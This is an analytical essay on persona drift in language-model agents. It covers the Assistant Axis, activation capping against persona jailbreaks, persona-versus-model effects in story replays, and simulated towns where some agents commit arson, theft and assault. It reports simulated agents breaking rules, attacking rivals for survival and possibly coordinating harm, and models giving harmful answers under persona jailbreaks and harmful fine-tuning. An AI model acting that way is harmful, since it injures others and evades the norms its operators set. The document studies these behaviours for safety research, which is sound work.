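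A direct experiment would place the same Claude agent in two towns. In the first, a single arsonist would attack it repeatedly while everyone else obeyed the law. In the second, most residents would rob each other and commit arson but leave the agent alone. If the agent broke the law only in the first town, that would suggest retaliation, while violations in the second would suggest that it had adopted its neighbors' norms. Each town would need several runs, because three violations by one agent in one published run are too few to establish a rate.

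## Whether a character holds over long interactions

A fourth possible explanation is that agents end up as lovers or arsonists because they lose the characters they started with. Researchers call this persona drift, but they use the term for at least four different changes. Depending on the change, a violent character would become milder or a mild one stranger.

### Four changes with one name

An agent prompted to play a ruthless water trader may lose that persona after a hundred messages and haggle no harder than anyone else. Or it may return to the Assistant persona and start offering its customers balanced advice. The two changes often coincide, but an agent that loses its assigned persona can instead adopt another character, such as its partner's.

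A third change can occur in a chatbot without an assigned persona. It starts out as the Assistant and leaves that persona if it begins to describe its childhood or a spiritual mission.

Some simulations let an agent rewrite a stored description of itself. An agent playing a dishonest trader, for example, might add a rule against cheating the dying. If it then follows that rule, it is faithful to its current description but not to the original one.

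An agent can drift toward the helpful assistant or away from it, so reporting only that it "drifted" leaves the direction unclear. The effect on safety also depends on the starting point. A ruthless trader who turns into the Assistant becomes less dangerous, and the reverse change makes the agent more dangerous.

Some measures of drift can't tell these changes apart. In their work on echoing, Luo and Laban asked each agent the same questions before and during a conversation, including what motivated it at this stage of its life. They converted the answers to embeddings and took the cosine distance between them:

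$$\text{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}(\text{emb}(r_t), \text{emb}(r_0))$$

Here $r_0$ is the answer before the conversation and $r_t$ is the answer at time $t$. A trader who became kinder could get the same score as one who became crueller. To tell which way the character changed, a researcher needs a second point of comparison, such as the same model's answers without a persona.

### Early measurements

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one copy had to reply in French and the other had to be joyful. The researchers then replaced the second copy's message in each round with a test question and had the first copy answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that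 the answer was in French.

In one study, researchers wrote 100 system prompts with matching tests and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between random pairs. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less over the rounds and gradually began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt within eight rounds. Only some of the prompts described a character, while others concerned languages, answer formats or facts to remember, so the result is about instructions in general.

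Li and colleagues looked for a cause in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so the share that goes to the system prompt is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s_B|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where $|s_B|$ is the number of tokens in the system prompt and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$. In the part of LLaMA2-7B that they plotted, this share stayed nearly flat while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Simple dilution would have looked different, because the share would have fallen with every new token, whoever wrote it. The researchers suspected that the loss of attention caused the drift, though they acknowledged that the plot shows only that the two occur together. A method that boosts attention to the system prompt gave a better balance of stability and performance than two alternatives,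 which is modest support for their suspicion.

In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model discuss 36 themes from a psychological study of how people become close. The researchers gave both copies fourteen questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th themes. The questionnaires produced 40 scores for traits such as extraversion and empathy. The researchers counted a score as stable if they found no statistically significant change.

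Choi and colleagues first tested nine models without assigned personas. Llama 3.1 kept 23 of the 40 scores stable in its 8B version but only 7 in its 405B version, and GPT-4o kept 5. They concluded that larger models drift more. From the logs, the small models seem to have been stable because they stayed in the Assistant persona, often answering that, as AIs, they had no such experiences. The larger models invented memories and regrets, and later answers could build on these. Much of the drift in this study is therefore the third kind, in which a model leaves the Assistant persona.

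Choi and colleagues also concluded that assigning a persona may not help a model keep its identity, but the counts are more mixed. GPT-4o went from 5 stable scores to 2 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and to 6 with emotionally sensitive ones. Llama 405B went from 7 to 16 with the first kind and to 10 with the second.

In both studies, models talked to other models, so the effect of a long conversation is hard to separate from the partner's influence. The kind of conversation may also matter. Ko and Geiping mention a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions that encouraged debate made agents' personas less stable.

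### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), each model answered questions from a fixed list instead of talking to a second agent. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues consisted of questions about the character, such as its favourite book, and others of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

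The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and added the same test questions at each cut. They could then compare Lestat's answers to the same question before any conversation and after a hundred rounds.

The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user asked for help with tasks. The longest dialogue, about 110,000 tokens, fitted easily in the model's context window, so the model could still read the character's description. Scores on a personality test moved away from the character's known traits and toward the scores of the same model without a persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from ordinary ones fell by 41%. The models were evidently returning to their default behavior rather than becoming erratic.

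This made them safer in one respect. At the start, models with a persona answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, but they refused more of these requests as the dialogue went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first described pressure points when asked how to cause the most pain, but refused after 102 rounds. The models also began to refuse more harmless requests in the dialogues about the character. After 102 rounds as Mary Sibley, Gemma refused to help stage a massacre for a television show, although it had helped at the start.

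Models with a persona also followed general instructions less well than models without one. In the interviews, this gap narrowed as the character faded, so the models gave better help partly because they had stopped playing the part. A model tutor that is supposed to teach by asking questions might likewise slip into giving correct answers, and the lesson would fail.

Larger models lost their characters more slowly, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that larger models drift more. Both results make sense if larger models are better at sustaining characters in general. They would keep an assigned character for longer, and would more readily invent one if they had none. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies used different models and measures.

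*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Yan and colleagues in which models gradually forgot the restrictions a user had set and reverted to their usual responses. The position of the character description may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents whose persona has lost its privileged place in the system prompt but is still visible in the conversation. Such an agent can read everything its character has said but may not keep speaking as that character.

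### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured movement away from the Assistant persona using the internal activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At each layer, these models represent each token as an activation vector, a long list of numbers.

For each of 275 roles, the researchers combined five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how far each answer was in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the fully in-character answers to get one role vector, and over the partly in-character answers to get another. They computed each vector only if there were at least ten answers of that type.

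They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next, and so on. The first component ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles fell into much the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

Next, the researchers located the model's ordinary answers in this space. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

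$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation for default answers, and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of the role vectors from fully in-character answers. Any such contrast would separate the Assistant from the average role, so it is more informative that $v$ points in much the same direction as the first component, which the researchers had computed from the roles alone. Their cosine was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

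Changing a model's position on the axis also changed its behaviour. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen normally generated answers stating that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it generated a claim that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. This resembles the spiritual conversations between copies of Claude, but Lu and colleagues did not test Claude.

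A single axis can't describe a whole character. In this study, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from the difference between ordinary and role-playing activations, but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction from the Assistant to its personas.

### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues used the axis to follow simulated conversations of up to fifteen turns. Three other models took turns playing the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The tested model had no system prompt.

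The models stayed close to the Assistant persona during coding and writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether an AI is aware of itself. This held for all three models and all three simulated users. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model close to the persona, while emotional confessions and demands to describe inner experience moved it away.

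The researchers then fitted a regression to predict a model's position from an embedding of the user's latest message alone, using about 15,000 messages per model. The regression explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. They concluded that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

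The first figure may largely reflect differences between topics, because the regression apparently covered all four topics at once. A message about a failing query shows that the conversation is about code, and the models stayed near the Assistant end in those conversations anyway. The low second figure is unsurprising because, if position depends on the message, a change in position depends on the difference between two messages, and the regression used only the later one. These results are compatible with a gradual effect within a conversation. A regression that included the model's previous position would test this better.

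One of their case studies shows that ordinary requests can bring a model back toward the Assistant persona. Qwen began as an information broker who helped with insider trading, far from the Assistant on the axis. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, and requests for explanations moved it closer. It had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but after enough explanations it refused half the time to help with a fake passport.

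In another case, closer to a love affair, a simulated user told Qwen about a trauma and then withdrew from other people. Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever", and supported the withdrawal as its position moved away from the Assistant end. Two agents in a town who confide in each other might have a similar effect, but only Qwen was tested here, and the user was a model playing a person in distress.

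Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that coding can affect a model's manner too. They collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, one of them 9,643 steps long. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy a personal question such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. A model that usually says it has no preferences might now choose Python. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The measure of drift was

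$$\Delta = \bar{J}_{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{\text{session}}$$

where $\bar{J}_{\text{session}}$ is the average score after the real session and $\bar{J}_{\text{filler}}$ the average after meaningless text of the same length.

In the long session, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. But all of them read a transcript that Claude had produced, so models from other companies may have been picking up Claude's manner. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165, and judge models from other families disagreed about whether it was positive or negative. Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

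The change was already present at the first of ten checkpoints in a session and then shrank slightly. It remained when the software replaced older parts of a session with a summary, which happened 169 times in the 57 sessions. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history, so working material in general seems to loosen the model's manner.

The findings of the two coding studies can both be true. Lu and colleagues measured activations while a model answered questions about code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked models about themselves after they had been coding for a while. The models in the second study still identified themselves as AIs, and naming a favourite language is a much smaller departure from the Assistant persona than claiming to come from São Paulo.

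A short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly every model. The reminder described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which was more or less the answer the judge was checking for. On some formatting tasks, a placebo exchange that did not mention the assistant's identity worked equally well.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold a model near the Assistant persona without giving it any reminder. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations at certain layers while the model is writing:

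$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the model's position on the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $\tau$ is 3. If the model's position is 5, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If its position is 1, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and moves the model up to 3. The "cap" is therefore a lower limit that changes only activations too far from the Assistant end.

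The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of answers, about where the average Assistant answer fell. The best results came from capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80.

They tested the method on persona jailbreaks, prompts that ask a model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. That reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of the answers harmful. The researchers also used these tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so capping may work less well against new jailbreaks.

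In a repeat of the insider-trading conversation with capping, Qwen still played the broker but suggested legal alternatives or refused. A designer might be able to keep a dramatic character and limit some of the harm it does. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the builders of Emergence World could not have applied it to Gemini through an ordinary commercial API. Lu and colleagues also did not test it on models trained to reason at length before answering.

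### Agents that edit their own characters

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied changes that agents deliberately made to their own characters. Their simulation put 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where any agent that ran out of water died. Each agent had two descriptions of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One was fixed, and the other started as a copy that the agent could edit. The prompt showed both on every turn, so an agent could not forget its original character.

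The personas included a medic who would not refuse aid to the dying and a poisoner whose only limit was refusing to kill children. Mire, one of the seven ruthless characters, had no moral boundaries. The researchers ran the world three times at each of three rates of water loss, with each run lasting up to 300 turns.

An agent could revise itself only after gathering enough important memories. The model then received both descriptions, a selection of those memories, and a warning that most reflections change nothing. Over the nine runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, of which 27 (24%) concerned self-deception. For example, an exiled negotiator named Seraveth wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

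The prompts contain no reference to self-deception, but they may have encouraged this kind of writing. They include instructions to compare an old self with a new one, to consider whether the agent has changed, and to rate a memory 9 out of 10 if it brought the agent to the edge of a core boundary and 10 if the agent betrayed or upheld a central value. The memories that trigger a revision are therefore likely to be about morality already. Ng and colleagues sorted the boundaries into themes after seeing them, and nobody independently repeated the sorting.

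In one run with the lowest rate of water loss, the ruthless characters appeared to improve, gaining a net nine boundaries, but the net gain in rules that protect others was one. Mire added five boundaries, four of which were about itself or had no moral content. The count of protective rules could be too low, because the classifier labels any line it doesn't recognise as self-directed or non-moral.

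In a second experiment, Ng and colleagues varied how much an agent had to remember before it could reflect. The ruthless group gained two protective boundaries at each of the two lower thresholds and none at the highest. Only eight of the 75 agents in these three runs revised themselves, too few to establish a trend.

The most important missing comparison is a run of the same world without assigned personas. If ordinary Haiku agents also added rules against self-deception and harm, the ruthless characters may have been sliding back to the Assistant persona when they wrote theirs. If only the ruthless characters added such rules, a better explanation would be the contrast between their personas and their training, or their experiences in the desert. Ng and colleagues list this control as future work, along with a world where water is plentiful.

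Deaths make the results harder to interpret because an agent that dies early never gets to reflect. In the run that produced the figure of nine boundaries, only three of the 25 agents survived. Hale, a trader who profits from scarcity, died before reflecting in six of his nine lives. In another, he revised himself five times, described himself as "capable of self-deception", and never completed a trade.

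A new boundary is also only text, which the software did not enforce. Ng and colleagues did not report whether agents that renounced harm attacked others less often. Comparing each agent's attacks per encounter before and after a revision would help show whether they did, at least for agents that lived long enough.

### Flora's character after twelve days

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for Flora's fires, because her job description appeared near the top of a fresh prompt every turn. Drifting back to the Assistant persona would have made her less destructive over time, but she set more fires on the twelfth day than on the fourth. Such drift might better explain Anchor's restraint in the mixed world, but only if Anchor was more aggressive at first, and the published totals don't show whether it was.

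Flora may have moved away from the Assistant persona as her conflicts and her relationship with Mira developed. But her job description, which mentioned destabilising rivals, already made her somewhat different from that persona. She could have been following that description closely when she burned down the town hall during a political struggle, in which case her character held.

With the full logs, a researcher could apply Ding and colleagues' method to Flora's prompts from the first, fourth and twelfth days, asking, for example, how she would respond to a rival's proposal or a neighbour's theft. Comparing her later answers with those from the first-day prompt would show how far she had moved. Comparing all three sets with answers from Gemini without a persona would show whether she had moved toward the model's default or away from it.

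## How much of a role comes from the model that plays it

If Gemini would have burned down the town hall whatever character it played, Flora's job description explains little about the fires. Testing this requires comparing what the model does as a character with what it does without one. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for thousands of individual choices, using characters from fiction instead of residents of a town.

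### Forty stories without their authors

The study used twenty English short stories published in 2026 and twenty unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts, all with characters whose goals conflicted. Each story was stopped 50% to 70% of the way through, and six models then took over the main characters: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. None of the models could continue the text from memory. Each model replayed all forty stories, for 240 replays in total.

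Each character's persona was a card listing its traits, values, manner of speaking, relationships, secrets and physical limits. A separate model, the worldkeeper, chose who acted next, decided what followed from each action and played the minor characters. No part of the software steered the plot. Another model acted as referee, reviewing every round and ending the replay when the central tension was settled, every character's goal was settled, or the story had stalled.

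A judge model then picked out 3,846 decision points, moments when a character made a choice with consequences, and placed each action on a scale of five labels:

- **Yield:** the character backs down, complies under pressure or drops a claim.
- **Hold:** it waits, watches or avoids acting.
- **Press:** it pursues its goal by ordinary means, such as asking, proposing or negotiating.
- **Oppose:** it openly refuses, accuses or challenges someone, without threatening harm.
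- **Cross:** it crosses a line by force, threat, coercion, theft, deception, concealment of key facts or rule-breaking.

For each decision point $d$, the judge first read the card and the situation without seeing what the character did. It named the label that the persona implied, plus a neighbouring label if the card clearly supported one, and these formed the implied set $I_d$. The judge also labelled the action in the replay, $y_d$, and the model's default action, $y_d^0$. To get the default, the researchers replaced the card with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and reran the turn with the same facts and replay so far.

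$$\text{adherence} = \Pr[y_d \in I_d], \qquad \text{efficacy} = \Pr[y_d \in I_d,\; y_d^0 \neq y_d]$$

Adherence is the share of choices that fit the persona. Efficacy is the share that fit it and also differ from the default.

In one story, two restorers named Caspar and Nell have finished a job in Lady Isolde Varne's manor and want to be paid and leave. In the thirteenth round of GPT-5.5's replay, Isolde orders the front door to stay shut and sends the two to separate rooms. Caspar's card puts solidarity with an endangered companion above his own comfort, so the judge expected him to oppose the order. He did, insisting that he and Nell stay together. Without the card, the same model had him walk toward the foyer as directed while looking for exits, which the judge labelled "press". Caspar's refusal counts toward adherence because it matched what the judge expected from his card, and toward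 efficacy because he chose differently without the card.

### What the personas changed

Adherence was between 0.80 and 0.86 for all six models, but efficacy was only 0.07 for Gemini and between 0.16 and 0.18 for the other five. Adherence was so much higher than efficacy because the model's default choice already fit the persona about three times in four. A character can therefore appear to follow its persona closely when the model would have made most of the same choices without one.

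The characters still remembered their roles. Their interview scores stayed high, with a median change of zero over a replay, and the efficacy figures exclude characters that failed the interviews. Isolde's card places her supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, she got full marks for her traits in every interview but backed away from a forceful act that her card called for, as Claude also did without the card.

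Based on their efficacy figures, Zhang and colleagues write that the persona changes fewer than one choice in five. But in their appendix they treat efficacy as a lower bound, because some of the persona's effect survived the card's removal: the model could still read earlier rounds that the card had influenced. Under two assumptions, they prove that the true share of choices the persona changes lies between efficacy and adherence. For Claude, that range is 16% to 83%, which is too wide to settle how large the share is.

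Chance, on the other hand, could have inflated the figure. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, and the researchers drew only one answer without the card. Some of the differences they credited to the persona might also have appeared if they had run the turn twice with the card in place. On a sample that people also labelled, efficacy was 0.18 by the human labels and 0.25 by the judge's.

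*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), using a different method, also found that an agent's model accounted for more of the variation in its commenting than its persona did. In simulations that mixed four models, the agent's model accounted for 31.7% of the variation and its persona for 5.6%. In simulations with two models, the figures were much closer, at 10.2% and 8.6%, but the agent's model and its partner's model together accounted for 27.8%.

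*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared a sceptical character with a warm, earnest one played by the same model. The two characters felt different to talk to but gave substantially the same advice. Wang and colleagues' games showed that the story affects behaviour more than the persona does. When they tried to recognise a persona in one game from its behaviour in another, they succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

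### When the persona called for crossing a line

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go, and that where persona and model diverge, "the model is the cautious one". Their breakdown by label supports this less than the wording suggests. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the published figures for matching and weaker actions.

| Persona's call | Share of choices | Action matched the call | Default matched the call | Action was weaker | Action was stronger |
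|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 0% |

Characters followed 80% of the calls to cross a line, a slightly lower rate than for calls to press or oppose, but higher than for calls to hold or yield. The evidence for a ceiling is the other 20%, which ended in something weaker. How often characters followed each kind of call is a fairer comparison than the direction of the misses, because "cross" is the top of the scale and every miss there has to be weaker, just as every miss on "yield" has to be stronger. Over all choices, the action was weaker than the call about 7% of the time and stronger about 10% of the time.

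Without a persona card, the models were more cautious than the characters. They fell short of what the role called for in one choice in six and exceeded it in one in ten, so the persona made the characters bolder. GPT-5.5 looks restrained because it crossed a line in only 64% of the cases where the role called for it, compared with 79% to 87% for the other five models.

The bottom row shows that the default, a model with no character to play, still crossed a line on 66% of the occasions when the card would have called for it. Part of this must come from the earlier rounds, because a character that has been hiding a theft will probably go on hiding it. Concealment also counts as crossing a line, so many of these acts may have been lies of omission rather than assaults. Still, the situation and the model together were usually enough to produce such an act, and the persona added 14 percentage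 points.

### Stories that stall

Overall, the replays were much less eventful than the originals. The judge rated mood, plot intensity, warmth of relationships and progress toward settling the central tension on seven-point scales at five moments in each story. Progress rose by about three points in the originals and by less than one in the replays.

In one love story scripted by a human author, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. In the original, she accepts, and two years later she and the other party to the deal are engaged. In all six replays by models, she neither accepts nor refuses, so the plot that leads to the engagement never starts.

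Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 originals settled their central tension. Of the rest, 118 replays ended in a standstill, 13 ended in some other resolution, and 102 reached the limit on rounds or running time while the story was still developing. Some of those 102 might have been resolved later.

Relationships in these replays were colder than in the originals, so "calm" isn't quite the right word. The difference was largest in the Chinese scripts, most of which end happily. By the last measurement, the replays of those scripts were more intense than the originals, presumably because the scriptwriters had resolved the quarrels and the models had not.

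The personas did not cause the stalling. When GPT-5.5 replayed every story without persona cards, 27 of the 40 replays ended in a standstill, compared with 24 when it had the cards. Whether the six models caused it is less clear. They all had the same worldkeeper, referee and instructions, and Zhang and colleagues did not swap any of these, so some of the common direction in the results may come from that shared setup.

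### Why Emergence World was more violent

Characters in the frozen stories avoided irreversible acts, while the Gemini agents in Emergence World committed 683 crimes. This contrast comes partly from how the acts were counted. According to the table, characters crossed a line in at least 15% of their consequential choices, whereas Gemini agents broke the rules in 5.3% of all their actions, most of which were routine. Still, nothing in the replays resembles Flora's 28 recorded fires. Several differences between the two simulations could explain this.

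The models are an obvious difference. Akkil and colleagues used older and cheaper ones, and Grok, which descended into violence fastest, was not used in the frozen stories. Gemini was used in both, in different versions, and it stands out in the stories too. The cards called for crossing a line at 25% of Gemini's decision points and 11% of GPT-5.5's, although the margins of error just overlap. Both models had the same cards, so Gemini's replays must have more often reached situations where the cards called for crossing a line.

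Agents in Emergence World also had to earn credits or die, a rule the frozen stories did not have. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a world that was running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Five other models, including two versions of Claude, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only six trials for each model and prompt, but the results fit the pattern in Emergence World, where the Claude agents committed no crimes under the same scarcity.

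Survival is a poor explanation for most of what happened there. Theft was the only crime that brought in credits, and just 24 of the 237 violations listed for the mixed world were thefts. Punching someone or setting a fire did not give an agent more energy. Pressure had a subtler effect in *The Energy Society* (2026), where agents live on a budget of tokens and competing agents sometimes gave one another self-serving advice. To measure the effect of scarcity in a town, researchers would have to vary the supply of resources, as *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) does by comparing scarce, moderate and abundant levels.

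The instructions differed as much as the economies did. Emergence World's prompt instructed agents to favor action over talk and listed punching among the ways to regain Influence. The prompt in the frozen stories allowed caution, waiting and de-escalation, and included the line "Never add drama for its own sake." Acts of force also worked differently. Flora could burn a building with one tool call, which always worked if she stood near enough. Isolde could only write that the door must stay shut, and the worldkeeper decided what happened.

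The referee is a less likely explanation. The characters never saw its verdicts, so it cannot have calmed them. It did, however, end a story after two consecutive rounds without real change, whereas a quarrel in Emergence World could go quiet for a day and then resume. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out that a single trusted engine applied the rules in Emergence World too, so having a central authority wasn't the difference either.

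The replays were also short, with a median of eighteen rounds, while the town ran for fifteen days. But length can't explain the Grok agents' fighting, which began within hours.

Of these differences, the model and the instructions seem the most important. The setting alone was not enough to produce crime, since the Claude town had none. But in the frozen stories, recent models, including Claude, did misbehave in some situations, so a model that was peaceful in one town may still misbehave elsewhere. Two fairly cheap experiments would help separate the causes: replaying the frozen stories with Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, and running a short version of the town with the stories' advice about caution in its prompt.

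### One role on two models

Emergence World includes one direct comparison of the same role on different models. Kade, the risk researcher, broke the rules in 0.07% of actions when running on Claude in the mixed world and in 3.6% when running on Grok in the all-Grok world. Akkil and colleagues cite this roughly fiftyfold difference as evidence that violations depend on the model, not the role.

But Kade's neighbours changed along with the model. In the mixed world, Kade lived among agents on four models. In the Grok world, all nine neighbours ran on Grok and were fighting from the first day, so Kade had more to retaliate for. If Kade had run on Grok in the mixed world and broken the rules as rarely as the Grok agents there (0.4% of actions), the difference from Claude would have been about sixfold.

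Comparing the all-Claude world with the all-Grok world cannot show how much of a role comes from the model, because changing the model in a single-model town changes both the agent and its neighbours. Testing each model alone would not show it either, because the differences between models in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) largely depended on the agents' awareness of company. The average similarity between agents' behaviour profiles was 0.56 in mixed groups, compared with 0.85 in single-model groups. When the researchers removed a two-line prompt that told each agent who it was and that it had peers, the similarity in mixed groups rose to 0.89.

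A test would need to vary Kade's model and its neighbours' models separately. It would run Kade on Claude and on Grok in the mixed town, with the other nine agents unchanged, and then on each model in a town where all the neighbours run on Grok. Kade's own model would be the main cause if the violations depended on it in both towns, and the neighbours would be if the violations depended on the town instead. Each version would need several runs, because Kade's rate on Claude is based on only three violations.

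## Whether roles or drift predict harmful coordination

A role can be a warning sign of harm without causing it. If couples in simulated towns go on to do more joint harm than other pairs, an operator who sees the label "romantic partner" appear has good reason to read the pair's messages more closely. That would have applied to Mira and Flora even if Gemini's own tendencies, and not the affair, led them to burn down buildings.

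Roles or drift can predict harmful coordination only if three premises hold. First, leaving the Assistant persona, or an assigned one, must make an agent more likely to do harm. Second, a role toward a partner must make the harm joint, so that each agent relies on the other. Third, the role or drift must come before the harm and help the operator predict it better than the model, prompt and setting alone would allow.

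### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues measured how the rate of harmful answers varies with a model's position on the Assistant Axis. They combined 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions to produce 2,750 opening answers at many positions on the axis. They followed each opening answer with a harmful question, such as one about strategies for a ransomware attack, and repeated this for 440 such questions. The share of harmful replies tended to rise with distance from the Assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near that end very rarely gave harmful replies.

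Position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in these shares, based on the squared correlations. It would predict a single reply less well, because averaging over 440 questions removes much of the randomness. Distance also doesn't capture direction. The "angel" and "demon" roles put a model about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona opens up the possibility of harmful traits, which is a weaker claim than that it produces them.

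The experiment also tested assigned roles rather than drift. A system prompt put the model far from the Assistant in its first answer, and that prompt was still in place when the harmful question was asked. A model told to be a demon may help with ransomware because of what the prompt asks for, regardless of its position on the axis. The data could separate the effect of position from that of the prompt, since each role has ten opening answers at slightly different positions. If the more distant answers within a single role led to more harm, position would help predict harm beyond the effect of the prompt.

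Steering experiments come closer to showing a cause. Lu and colleagues steered models along the axis while giving them the same persona jailbreaks used to test capping. Steering toward the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers, while steering away from it increased them only slightly. The jailbreaks already worked most of the time, so the rate had limited room to rise.

Other researchers have looked for specific bad characters inside a model instead of measuring its general distance from the good one. They study emergent misalignment, the general misconduct that can follow narrowly harmful training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that such training activates a "toxic persona" feature, and that a model behaves worse when this feature is strengthened and better when it is weakened. Sometimes researchers could tell from the feature that a training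 procedure was going wrong before the model's sampled answers showed it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

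This is good evidence that a harmful character inside a model can cause harmful answers. It is less useful for understanding a town of agents, because the harmful fine-tuning changed the models' parameters, while Flora's model did not change between the first day and the twelfth. It is also unclear whether such fine-tuning moves the Assistant toward a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that it instead damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. The paper proposes adding a training objective that preserves this ability and checking whether the Assistant still turns harmful.

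The premise about drift therefore holds only partly. Moving away from the Assistant raises the risk, but how much depends on what the model moves toward. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the risk falls when a model moves back, since models playing fictional characters refused more harmful requests as the characters faded. All of these experiments tested a single model answering questions, so none of them measured coordination between agents.

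### Two arsonists or one plot

Some roles make joint harm less likely, since sworn enemies are unlikely to work together. Blackbox and Anchor hit each other in the Grok world, and Kade threatened and robbed Flora in the mixed one, but none of the three relied on another agent. The idea that a role leads agents to cause harm together applies mainly to lovers and accomplices, who in Emergence World are Mira and Flora.

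The two agents burned buildings on the same days, but this is weak evidence of a joint plan. If each set fires on six of the nine days from day 4 to day 12, for example, they would overlap on at least three days whatever they intended, and on four on average if they chose their days independently at random.

The full logs would be more informative. Agents can whisper to a neighbour, send messages from a distance, create events and pass a memory to another agent. If Mira and Flora had a joint plan, these calls might show how they divided up the buildings. The logs might also show one of them waiting for the other, which an agent acting alone has no reason to do. A diary entry written afterwards that called a fire "our work" would be weaker evidence, since an agent can claim a share in something it only heard about.

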